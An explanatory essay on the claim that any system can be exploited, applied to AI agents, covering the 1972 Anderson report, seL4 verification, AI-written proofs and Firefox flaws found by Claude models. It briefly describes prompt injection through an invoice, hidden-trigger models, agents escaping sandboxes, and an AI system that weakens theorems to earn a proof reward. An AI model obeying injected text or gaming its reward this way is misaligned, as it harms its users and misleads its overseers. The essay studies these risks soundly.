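# Can Any Computer System Be Exploited? The Security Argument Applied to AI Agents

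## What the argument says and what it would have to show

A common saying in computer security is that any system can be exploited, because somebody with enough time and skill will find a way in. People now apply this to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads messages, runs commands and acts on other computers, sometimes with little supervision. They conclude that an outsider could take over an agent, and that an agent could break into the systems around it. People use the saying to mean several things, and whether it supports either conclusion depends on which one they mean.

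### The terms, in one small example

Suppose a small firm gives its bookkeeper an assistant that reads the invoices arriving by email, writes short programs to add them up, runs those programs and sends back a summary. The assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. A model alone only produces text, but an LLM agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, in this case a mail reader and a shell (a program that runs commands on a computer). *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model's output names an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round.

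The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also calls it a scaffold. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes it from the environment, meaning the files, mailboxes and databases on which the agent works. If the model writes a command that would delete a folder, the harness runs the command, blocks it or asks the bookkeeper first. The harness can therefore stop a model's mistake before it takes effect, but even a good model can do damage if its harness is carelessly built.

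To open the mailbox, the harness needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. A cautious firm would also run the agent's programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a host machine. The agent's programs run inside it as they would on an ordinary computer, and if the sandbox works, they cannot reach the bookkeeper's own files on the host.

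A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone break a system's security rules. Many of the definitions of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also include weak procedures and controls. Under those broader definitions, a firm that never cancels former employees' passwords has a vulnerability even if its code is correct. In the bookkeeper's case, the mailbox token might permit sending mail when the task only requires reading it, or the program that opens attachments might mishandle a malformed file. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to get a forbidden result. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or uses it, so no fix is available yet.

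NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The assistant's attack surface includes its inbox, so anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in content the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. For example, an invoice might include a line addressed to the agent below the total. Researchers have hijacked office assistants and coding agents this way. The sender doesn't need a bug in the mail reader, the shell or the sandbox.

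### Tiger teams and the Anderson report

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the saying to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which let several people work on one machine from separate terminals. Programs belonging to different users shared the same memory. Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that the designers of such a system had to treat its users' programs as hostile. The defence establishment also began to use "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tested a system's security controls by trying to get around them.

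In 1972 the US Air Force convened a panel to ask how one computer could hold classified data while people without clearance used it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's findings, among them that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". The argument rests more on what happened after the tests than on this record. After a successful penetration of one large system, engineers spent 10 to 15 person-years over six months making more than 250 changes to its operating system. A second penetration exercise then succeeded in less than one person-week.

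Anderson concluded from such experience that a tiger team can reveal flaws, but engineers who repair them cannot be sure they have repaired them all. If the team finds no flaws, the system's security is still unknown. The panel called patching known faults "futile" as a way to get the security the Air Force wanted, and it roughly estimated what the alternatives would cost.

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Estimated cost to penetrate |
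|---|---|---|
| As it stands | none | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned and rewritten | $10 million | "blocked" |

These are one panel's estimates for the machines of its day. People remember the second row, in which half a million dollars of repairs adds $5,000 to the attacker's costs, but the last row points the other way. The panel blamed designs whose makers had never imagined a hostile user. It did not claim that every system must be exploitable, and it described the problem as "neither hopeless nor solved".

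The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough to analyze completely. A Honeywell operating system that the panel examined had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, most of which ran with the memory checks suspended, so it was too large to analyze completely and did not check every attempt. "Blocked" was a forecast in 1972, because by the panel's account no commercial system met the standard.

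The tiger teams' record needs a qualification, because the panel was mainly concerned with users who could write and run their own programs on the target machine. Anderson noted that the threat grows with the amount of programming a user can do, and that most systems limited to fixed queries gave a malicious user too few tools to seize control, though careless design might still let data out. The bookkeeper's assistant belongs with the more dangerous systems because it runs code, and a stranger's email can influence which code it runs.

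### Four steps from flaw to harm

Getting from "any system can be exploited" to a serious harm takes four steps:

1. Existence: a flaw is there.
2. Discovery: someone finds it.
3. Exploitation: the finder can make it work.
4. Consequence: the result matters before anyone stops it.

The engineering association IEEE similarly notes that a vulnerability does no harm without an attacker capable of using it and a path by which to reach it. The saying is most plausible as a claim that flaws exist, since few engineers would bet that the bookkeeper's arrangement has none. But people who repeat it as a warning usually want to establish the fourth step, and the word "can" lets them reach it without arguing for the two steps in between. The flaw in the attachment reader may sit in a routine that no invoice ever triggers. The first person to find it may be a maintainer, who repairs it. An attacker who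 finds it first may manage to crash the program without controlling it, or may gain control of a virtual machine that holds only one month's invoices.

The 1972 evidence has the same gap. The tiger teams established the first three steps for the systems they attacked, but they had the owners' consent, so the fourth step was still only a fear about what an enemy would do. The panel knew of no evidence that anyone had maliciously planted a hidden entrance in the system software of the time, though it saw no technical obstacle to doing so.

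Some arithmetic shows why existence is the easy step. Suppose a system has 200 components, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that all 200 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 13%, so

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

If each of a system's 200 components has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the system has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Fixing one flaw does little to lower that chance, because the other 199 components still have an 86% chance of containing another. The engineers with their 250 changes were in roughly this position. If the chance per component is 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. A system with very few components, each checked with great care, could do far better, which is why the panel demanded a small mechanism. The calculation therefore describes a typical large system and cannot establish a claim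 about all systems. Proofs about what no program can decide are a different kind of argument, and they belong with the case of the kernel whose makers proved it correct.

If each later step (discovery, exploitation and consequence) had an even chance given the step before, the 87% would fall to about 11% for this one system. Those even chances are invented for illustration, but any chances short of certainty would lower the figure. The lower figure should reassure the bookkeeper more than the public, because an attacker who does not care which firm falls, and who tries 20 similar firms with independent chances of 11%, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The saying does not distinguish between the claim that some system will be exploited and the claim that this system will be, and the first is much easier to defend.

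### What layers of protection buy

Defenders mostly accept that flaws exist and try to break the chain later on. Defence in depth means placing several protections in sequence, so that one failure alone does not let an attack succeed. *Defense-in-Depth*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, starts from the premise that no single measure can stop every threat. The bookkeeper's firm might screen incoming mail for suspicious text, have a second program review each command before it runs, and confine whatever runs to a sandbox.

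Suppose each of the three fails against 10% of attacks, independently of the others. All three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. Mediocre protections have combined into a good one. Now add a shared fault, present in 5% of cases, that defeats all three at once. It might be a stolen administrator's credential that can switch every one of them off. The chance of total failure becomes

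0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times worse. Improving the individual protections hardly helps after that. If each failed only 1% of the time, the total would still be 5.0%, because nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. This is a reason to prefer protections that differ in kind, and one of the definitions of defence in depth from NIST does refer to layering "heterogeneous security technologies".

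Independence works against the defender in the first calculation, but the defender relies on it in the second. In the first, 200 separately written components give 200 separate chances of a flaw. If all 200 were copies of one component, the chance of any flaw would be 1%, but that flaw would be in every copy.

There are two further reasons to distrust the 0.1%. First, multiplying the failure rates makes sense only if an attack has to pass all three protections. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and divides an agent into seven layers, including its memory, its tools and its links to other agents. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A screen on incoming mail does nothing about a malicious add-on tool, so a firm facing that attack has at most two protections, even if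 its design includes three. Second, attacks are not random, because an attacker who can study the defences and keep trying will look for the 10% of attacks that get through.

### The agent as victim and the agent as attacker

Applied to AI, the argument splits into two, one about agents that someone attacks or tampers with and one about agents that pose a threat without being compromised. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from developers and researchers, describes three groups of risks. The first is attacks through the data an agent meets, such as prompt injection, or through data that corrupts its training. The second is models in which someone has deliberately placed a hidden trigger. The third is models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens other people's data or systems,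 for instance because the model pursues its task in a way its designers did not intend.

When the agent is the victim, the flaw is in the model, the harness or a tool, and an outsider has to find and exploit it. The agent's permissions limit the damage. Someone who hijacks the bookkeeper's assistant can do whatever its mailbox token and shell allow, which might be trivial or ruinous. When the agent is the attacker, the flaw is in somebody else's system or in the sandbox around the agent, and the agent has to find and exploit it. A person may have told it to attack, a kind of misuse that NIST excluded from its request, or it may break in while pursuing a task that nobody meant to involve a break-in.

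Evidence for one application is weak evidence for the other. An agent could be easy to hijack but very bad at finding flaws, and a very capable one could resist injected instructions but still break out of its sandbox. One attack can involve both applications, though. He et al. describe an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards and uses the agent to probe remote services for vulnerabilities. They also describe a harm that fits neither application, in which a model picks the wrong file name and, with no attacker involved, sends a confidential document to someone without clearance to read it. This security failure involves no exploit, so it should not count as support for the saying.

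The 1972 panel's $3,000 figure was mostly the cost of up to a month of a specialist's time. If AI agents can do that work, which the panel could not have accounted for, finding and exploiting flaws becomes cheaper for anyone who has an agent, including maintainers trying to find flaws first. This does not change whether flaws exist, and the consequences of an exploit still depend on permissions, layers of protection and how quickly somebody notices.

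A public case may therefore support some steps of the argument and not others. A flaw that maintainers find and repair before anyone attacks is evidence that flaws exist and can be discovered. An escape from a laboratory sandbox is also evidence that they can be exploited. Only an incident that had consequences that mattered before anyone stopped it supports the fourth step, and even then it is evidence about that system under the conditions at the time.

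## A kernel with a proof of correctness, and what theory rules out

The tiger teams' record covers only the computers of one period. For firmer support for the saying, people sometimes cite theorems about what no program can work out. These theorems limit general procedures for checking programs, but they leave open whether any particular program has a flaw. The best evidence on that question comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification.

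### What no procedure can decide

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem generalizes this to any property of what programs compute (as opposed to how their text looks) that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

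No tool can always tell whether a program ever prints the firm's password. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops. We could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program would print the password exactly when P stops, so checking it with the tool would tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no tool can do this for every program.

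Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1984) contains a related argument about virus detection. For any supposedly perfect detector, one can describe a program that checks itself with the detector and then does the opposite of the detector's prediction, so the detector is wrong about that program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the wrapping argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their program runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. A procedure that could recognize every harmful program would thus solve Turing's problem, so they concluded that no computation can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

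*Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, contains the result closest to everyday security. They modelled a system as a table in which each cell lists the rights that one user or program (a "subject") has over another subject or a file. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or files. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it, for example whether a temporary worker could ever gain the right to read the payroll.

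Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no procedure answers this for every system, by building a Turing machine inside the table. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite list of instructions. The construction goes as follows:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on that square becomes a right the subject holds over itself.
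2. Each subject holds an "own" right over the next one, which records the order of the squares.
3. The subject for the square that the machine is reading holds one more right, which stands for the machine's current state.
4. Each instruction becomes a command that checks for the matching symbol and state, replaces the symbol, and moves the state right to a neighbouring subject. If the machine runs off the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject.

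The right that represents the machine's final state then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could answer the safety question for every system could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine stops.

The construction needs commands that perform several operations at once and can create subjects without limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the safety question is decidable if each command performs only one elementary operation. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that for take-grant, a more restricted scheme, a procedure can answer the safety question in time proportional to the size of the system. The designers of seL4 based their early model of its access rules on take-grant, to which the impossibility result does not apply.

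The fact that no procedure is right about every program doesn't mean that every program has a flaw. A program that prints "hello" and stops never reveals a password, and this is easy to prove. The theorems also assume that the procedure must answer yes or no. A checker that may answer "cannot tell", and that rejects whatever it cannot approve, can be right every time it approves a program, though it will reject some harmless ones.

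That drawback matters to anyone who has to accept programs from strangers, and the bookkeeper's firm is partly in this position because its agent writes new programs every day. No screen can pass every harmless program and stop every harmful one, but the firm can still confine the programs. For example, a computer with no network connection keeps a program off the network without anyone having to work out what the program does. Confinement is also a difficulty for the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, which rules out a perfect test for harmful programs but applies less to restrictions placed on all programs alike.

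The Linux kernel contains a cautious checker, which inspects small programs written for a facility called eBPF before they run inside the kernel. It is meant to refuse any program it cannot show to be safe. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reported that Claude had found more than a hundred correctness errors in this checker. One, dating from 2020, made the checker approve a dangerous memory read, which could let a local user gain higher privileges. The checker is itself a complicated program that nobody had proved correct, and no theorem made this error unavoidable.

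Even when a flaw exists, it may be impossible to exploit. Thomas Dullien's *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017) treats a program as imitating an intended machine that has a limited set of permitted states. A flaw can put the computer into a state that corresponds to none of them, and the program's code then keeps transforming that state in ways nobody designed. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, and defines exploitation as programming it through chosen inputs until it breaks a security rule.

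Dullien compared two versions of a small program that stores secrets under passwords, against an attacker who can flip one bit of its memory at any chosen moment. The version that kept its data in linked lists was exploitable. Dullien proved that attacking the version that used a flat table gave no meaningful advantage over guessing passwords. The proof covers a tiny program and excludes side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use.

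### How a proof connects a specification to machine code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every protection above it. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the functions that need such control. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. It is small enough to come close to the reference monitor that the 1972 panel proposed. A program on seL4 can reach a block of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it, a token the kernel stores that grants specific rights over one object.

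Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. The specification for seL4 describes in logic what each kernel operation does, but not how the kernel does it. The levels below it are a more detailed design, the C code, and the binary, which is the machine instructions the processor runs. The proof connects each level to the one above by a technique called refinement.

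Suppose the specification requires only that the kernel choose some program that is ready to run. The C code keeps the ready programs in a queue and takes the first. The engineers define a relation R, which holds between an abstract state *a* and a concrete state *c* when the queue in *c* contains exactly the programs in the ready set of *a*. They then prove the following about every step the code can take:

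if R(*a*, *c*) holds and the code can go from *c* to *c′*, then the specification allows a step from *a* to some *a′* for which R(*a′*, *c′*) holds.

If R holds when the kernel starts, it holds after one step, then after two, and so on without end. Whatever the code does, the specification permits it:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

This argument covers every input, not just the ones somebody thought to test. Most of the work goes into invariants, which are facts that must be true at every moment for the step-by-step argument to hold. In the example, one invariant would be that the queue never loops back on itself.

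For the last link, a separate set of tools checks that the compiler's output means what the proof took the C code to mean. This extends the chain:

behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The proof shows that the kernel matches its specification, but the specification itself could be insecure. The team therefore also proved security properties of the specification. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that it cannot obtain data without permission. Integrity holds for the code too, because the code does only what the specification allows. Confidentiality takes more work because it compares pairs of runs. What one program can observe must stay the same when another program's secrets change. If the specification left a choice open, the code could leak a secret by making that choice depend on it, so the team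 first had to remove such choices from the specification.

The proofs hold for particular processors and settings. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, lists most of the results below. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification effort, announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August 2026.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
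|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed |

All of this applies to a kernel running on a single processor core, although most computers now have several. In June 2026, Proofcraft also finished the RISC-V functional correctness proof for a version of the kernel with the scheduling controls that cars and aircraft need.

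seL4's original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, according to Heiser, excluding reusable tools. It covered 8,500 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The confidentiality proof took another 3.5 person-years. Heiser argues that this is no more effort than engineers spend on conventional high-assurance software, which comes with no proof. But effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, and even at seL4's rate per line, a system of ten million lines would need about 13,000 person-years.

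### The assumptions, and the flaws people found in them

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The kernel's developers don't claim this. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, says the proofs assume that the hardware works as the model describes and that the boot code, hand-written assembly code and cache-management code are correct. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long an operation takes. A proof also establishes only what its authors stated, which may differ from what they meant.

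Murray and van Oorschot say a proof is useful because it concentrates doubt on its assumptions. An attacker who knows about the proof will look there too, so the assumptions are the right place to test the saying that any computer system can be exploited.

Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a system's login program. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it builds both behaviors into the new compiler. Neither program's source code reveals the tampering, and Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect anyone from untrusted tools.

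The binary proof for seL4 is a good answer to most of this. It checks the compiler's output against the C code, so engineers don't need to trust the compiler. A backdoor in the kernel's binary would be behaviour that the C code lacks, and the check would fail. The checking tools are compiled programs too, but to get past them an attacker would have to corrupt several tools with separate origins so that their errors agreed. That is far harder than corrupting one compiler, though no theorem excludes it. On 64-bit Arm and x86, where no binary proof is listed, engineers still have to trust the compiler. Ordinary compiler mistakes are a likelier problem there than sabotage. The release notes for seL4's July 2026 version mention one such mistake on RISC-V, where GCC 14.2 mistranslated a system call.

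Modern processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and executing instructions before the prediction is confirmed. They discard the results if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and another program may be able to infer secrets from them by timing its own work. Researchers published this class of attack, called Spectre, in January 2018. Rowhammer is a different hardware fault, in which heavy use of some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring cells.

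Neither Rowhammer nor Spectre contradicts the seL4 theorems. The model behind the proofs assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, which excludes Rowhammer, and it leaves out timing, which Spectre relies on. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a valid proof cannot be wrong about its model, but that evidence can overturn a claim about the security of a real machine. A firm with secrets on an affected processor would have been exposed even though the proof was still valid. The need to assume that hardware matches the model supports the saying fairly well, because nobody can prove that a physical chip matches its description in every respect.

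**The code outside the proof.** The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three security fixes. Two of them affected verified configurations, and both corrected errors in code that the proofs assume to be correct. The first error, which the Foundation rated critical, was in cache handling on some 32-bit Arm systems and was present in every earlier version. It let a program with enough authority over memory crash the whole machine. The second, rated medium, let one program overwrite a processor register that another was using.

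The third flaw was worse because it let a virtual machine and the program managing it together run arbitrary code inside the kernel on certain x86 systems. That configuration had no proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) records a crash bug, also in an unproved configuration, that had been present since version 4.0.0. After version 16, the developers audited the unproved code in verified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues that version 17 fixed.

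In November 2012 the seL4 team completed its proof about the flow of information between programs. Within a month Anna Lyons found a channel that the proof did not cover. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when switching from one program to another, so a program could have signalled to one it had no permission to contact. The proof's model of the hardware left this state out because the kernel never used it. The team then looked for other omissions by going through a fuller model of the processor, again with proofs.

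Software that runs before the kernel can also have flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. This firmware starts the machine and hands it over to the operating system. An internal research model helped find the flaw, and the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The case did not involve seL4, but a verified kernel on such a server would depend on unverified firmware.

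### What happened in the verified part

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects since 2009 in the code the proofs cover, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof. Over the same years, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The Foundation has an interest in reporting a good record, and far fewer people attack seL4 than Linux. Still, the code is public, and the comparison is between verified and unverified parts of one kernel, written by the same people. According to Heiser, the US defence research agency DARPA also invited hackers at a 2021 conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded.

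Outsiders ran a more systematic test on CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, translated them with several compilers and compared the results. They were looking for wrong-code errors, in which a compiler silently turns a correct program into one that gives wrong answers. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in the development version of CompCert, which they tested for the equivalent of about six years on one processor. They had found errors in earlier versions, in parts that the proof did not cover.

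Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found something similar in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), which examined three systems that coordinate groups of computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in specifications, verification tools and the code joining verified parts to unverified ones. They found none in the verified protocols.

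As far as anyone knows, the claim that any system can be exploited is therefore false for the 8,500 lines of C that the first proof covered, if exploiting code means making it violate its specification. The claim is still plausible for the machines that run that code. The proof leaves attackers a much smaller area to search, but developers were still finding critical flaws in that area in 2026.

### Whether AI can write the proofs for large systems

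seL4 is tiny, and its cost was the usual reason for thinking that proofs would never matter to most software. In 2026 that cost fell sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, some 900 times as much as the first seL4 proof. The theorems establish that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash in the tested code. While constructing them, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

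Two more projects followed within three weeks. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about a complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. The Anthropic proofs were for RISC-V, a simpler design that few people use to run these libraries. For example, a routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version that Leip examined and 316 in the x86 version. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, with more than three million lines of proof.

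Optimists think this changes the contest between attackers and defenders. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues that an attacker needs one good bug while a defender has to find them all, and that AI worsens this imbalance by making bugs easy to find. Galois thinks defenders can't win by patching faster but could win by proving that whole classes of bug are absent. The 1972 panel made the same complaint about patching, but this remedy is new. It doesn't require proving everything, and proofs covering isolation between programs, access control and cryptography would be enough to start with.

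The sceptics mostly accept that AI can write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficulty now lies in the model of the program and the specification, neither of which a proof checker can verify. They cite a test in which a language model was asked to describe how a particular database coordinates its servers, and largely reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with the database. Across leading language models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

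Another of their examples shows how a valid proof can be worthless. A model had to formalize a deliberately false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model defined *x* as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. A security theorem can be worthless for the same reason if it assumes a situation that never arises. An AI system rewarded for finishing proofs can earn that reward by weakening the theorem when the program has a bug.

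Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When a proof took a team of specialists years, readers could assume the theorem was worth proving, because the team's reputation depended on it. Keles thinks this assumption fails once AI produces proofs in bulk.

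The 2026 projects partly escape the criticism because the properties they prove are easy to state. "This library never crashes" needs no long specification, and the Anthropic project took its specifications from existing tests. Working on the compiled code also removes the danger that a model misdescribes the source code. But never crashing is a much weaker property than what the seL4 team proved, since a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. OpenNET notes that the proofs leave out programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and faulty hardware. Leip's theorem assumes one specific processor model and no outside interference with the program. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages,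 not the whole of Signal's library.

An experiment that Antipov reports suggests that much of the difficulty lies in specifying what the code should do. Anthropic took 21 logic errors that developers had already fixed in four open-source projects and had its Mythos 5 model look for them by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. The model found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, but only 8 without that hint. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 without hints, so writing specifications may be getting easier too, though newer models may remember some of the old bugs.

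This suggests that AI-written proofs will spread first through software whose purpose people can state exactly, such as compression, cryptography, file formats and kernels. This includes much of the software that attackers reach first. Keles doubts that such proofs will get far with the parts closest to users, where nobody has a formula for what counts as correct. The bookkeeper's assistant has components of both sorts. Engineers could specify which files its sandbox may touch and prove that the sandbox meets that specification, but nobody has defined in logic what it means for a language model to summarize an invoice without being tricked by it. Researchers working on provably safe agents therefore concentrate on the ordinary software around the model.

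## Firefox and the question whether flaws run out

Mozilla's browser Firefox has millions of lines of code and no proof of correctness, so its developers look for flaws and fix the ones they find. The 1972 panel called that approach futile for the operating systems of its day. Whether it is still futile depends largely on how many flaws there are, and in 2026 AI models began finding them fast enough for that number to matter in practice.

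### What the searches found

A browser is hard to defend because it runs code from every site its user visits. Specialists have spent two decades looking for flaws in Firefox, both by reading its source code and by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for failures.

Early in 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may let an attacker fill that memory with their own data. In two weeks, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

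*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system Mozilla then built to search for flaws. Mozilla's earlier experiments with language models had produced too many plausible but false reports. The new system lets the model check a suspected flaw by building a test case and running it against the browser, which weeds out most false reports. Engineers still have to remove duplicates, rate each flaw and write or review the repair, and more than 100 people contributed code.

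The largest batch came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model identified. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the other 152, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found 111, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other models, and a third by fuzzing and other older methods. One of the flaws Mozilla has described was 15 years old and another was 20, so experts had missed both for years.

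### What Mozilla counted as a vulnerability

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Moderate flaws require unusual and complex steps from the victim, and low ones are nuisances such as a harmless crash.

Mozilla bases the high rating on symptoms, such as a test tool reporting that the browser has read memory it should not have. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check, because its engineers would rather spend the time finding the next flaw and don't want to dismiss one as harmless by mistake. The 271 are therefore flaws that an attacker might be able to exploit, and Mozilla hasn't said how many an attacker could. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the earlier batch of flaws it had submitted, and the model succeeded with two, on a test setup without the browser's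 sandbox.

The sandbox matters because Firefox runs each website in a confined process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside that process and another to get out. Several of the reports Mozilla published describe flaws of the second kind and assume the attacker can already run code inside the process. Mozilla's logs also show many failed attempts to escape by a route that security researchers had used in recent years. Mozilla had closed that route by changing the browser's design instead of fixing each case separately. The Firefox results are very good evidence that flaws exist and that AI can find them. They provide much less evidence of exploitation, and they involve no harm to anyone.

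### Whether the rate has fallen

Later counts are hard to compare because Mozilla has changed its counting. Software makers list flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mozilla used to bundle the memory flaws its own staff found into a few CVE entries per release. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* counted 41 entries for Firefox 150, but three were bundles covering 316 flaws in total, so the release fixed about 354. Mozilla listed 40 entries for Firefox 152 and 63 for Firefox 153, each with three bundles of unstated size.

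By October the practice had changed, and Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that every flaw now gets its own entry. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) puts the total for that release at 77. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports 167 for the next release.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Weeks since previous major release | Entries | Individual flaws |
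|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | 4 | 41 | about 354 |
| Firefox 152 | 16 June | 4 | 40 | unknown |
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 5 | 63 | unknown |
| Firefox 158 | 13 October | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 2 | 167 | 167 |

The two October releases together cover four weeks and 244 flaws, about a third fewer than Firefox 150. A second comparison counts security fixes instead of CVE entries. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, so this year's total is at least 1,260 to 1,890 over nine months. Subtracting the 550 or so from February to April leaves roughly 120 to 220 a month for the following six months.

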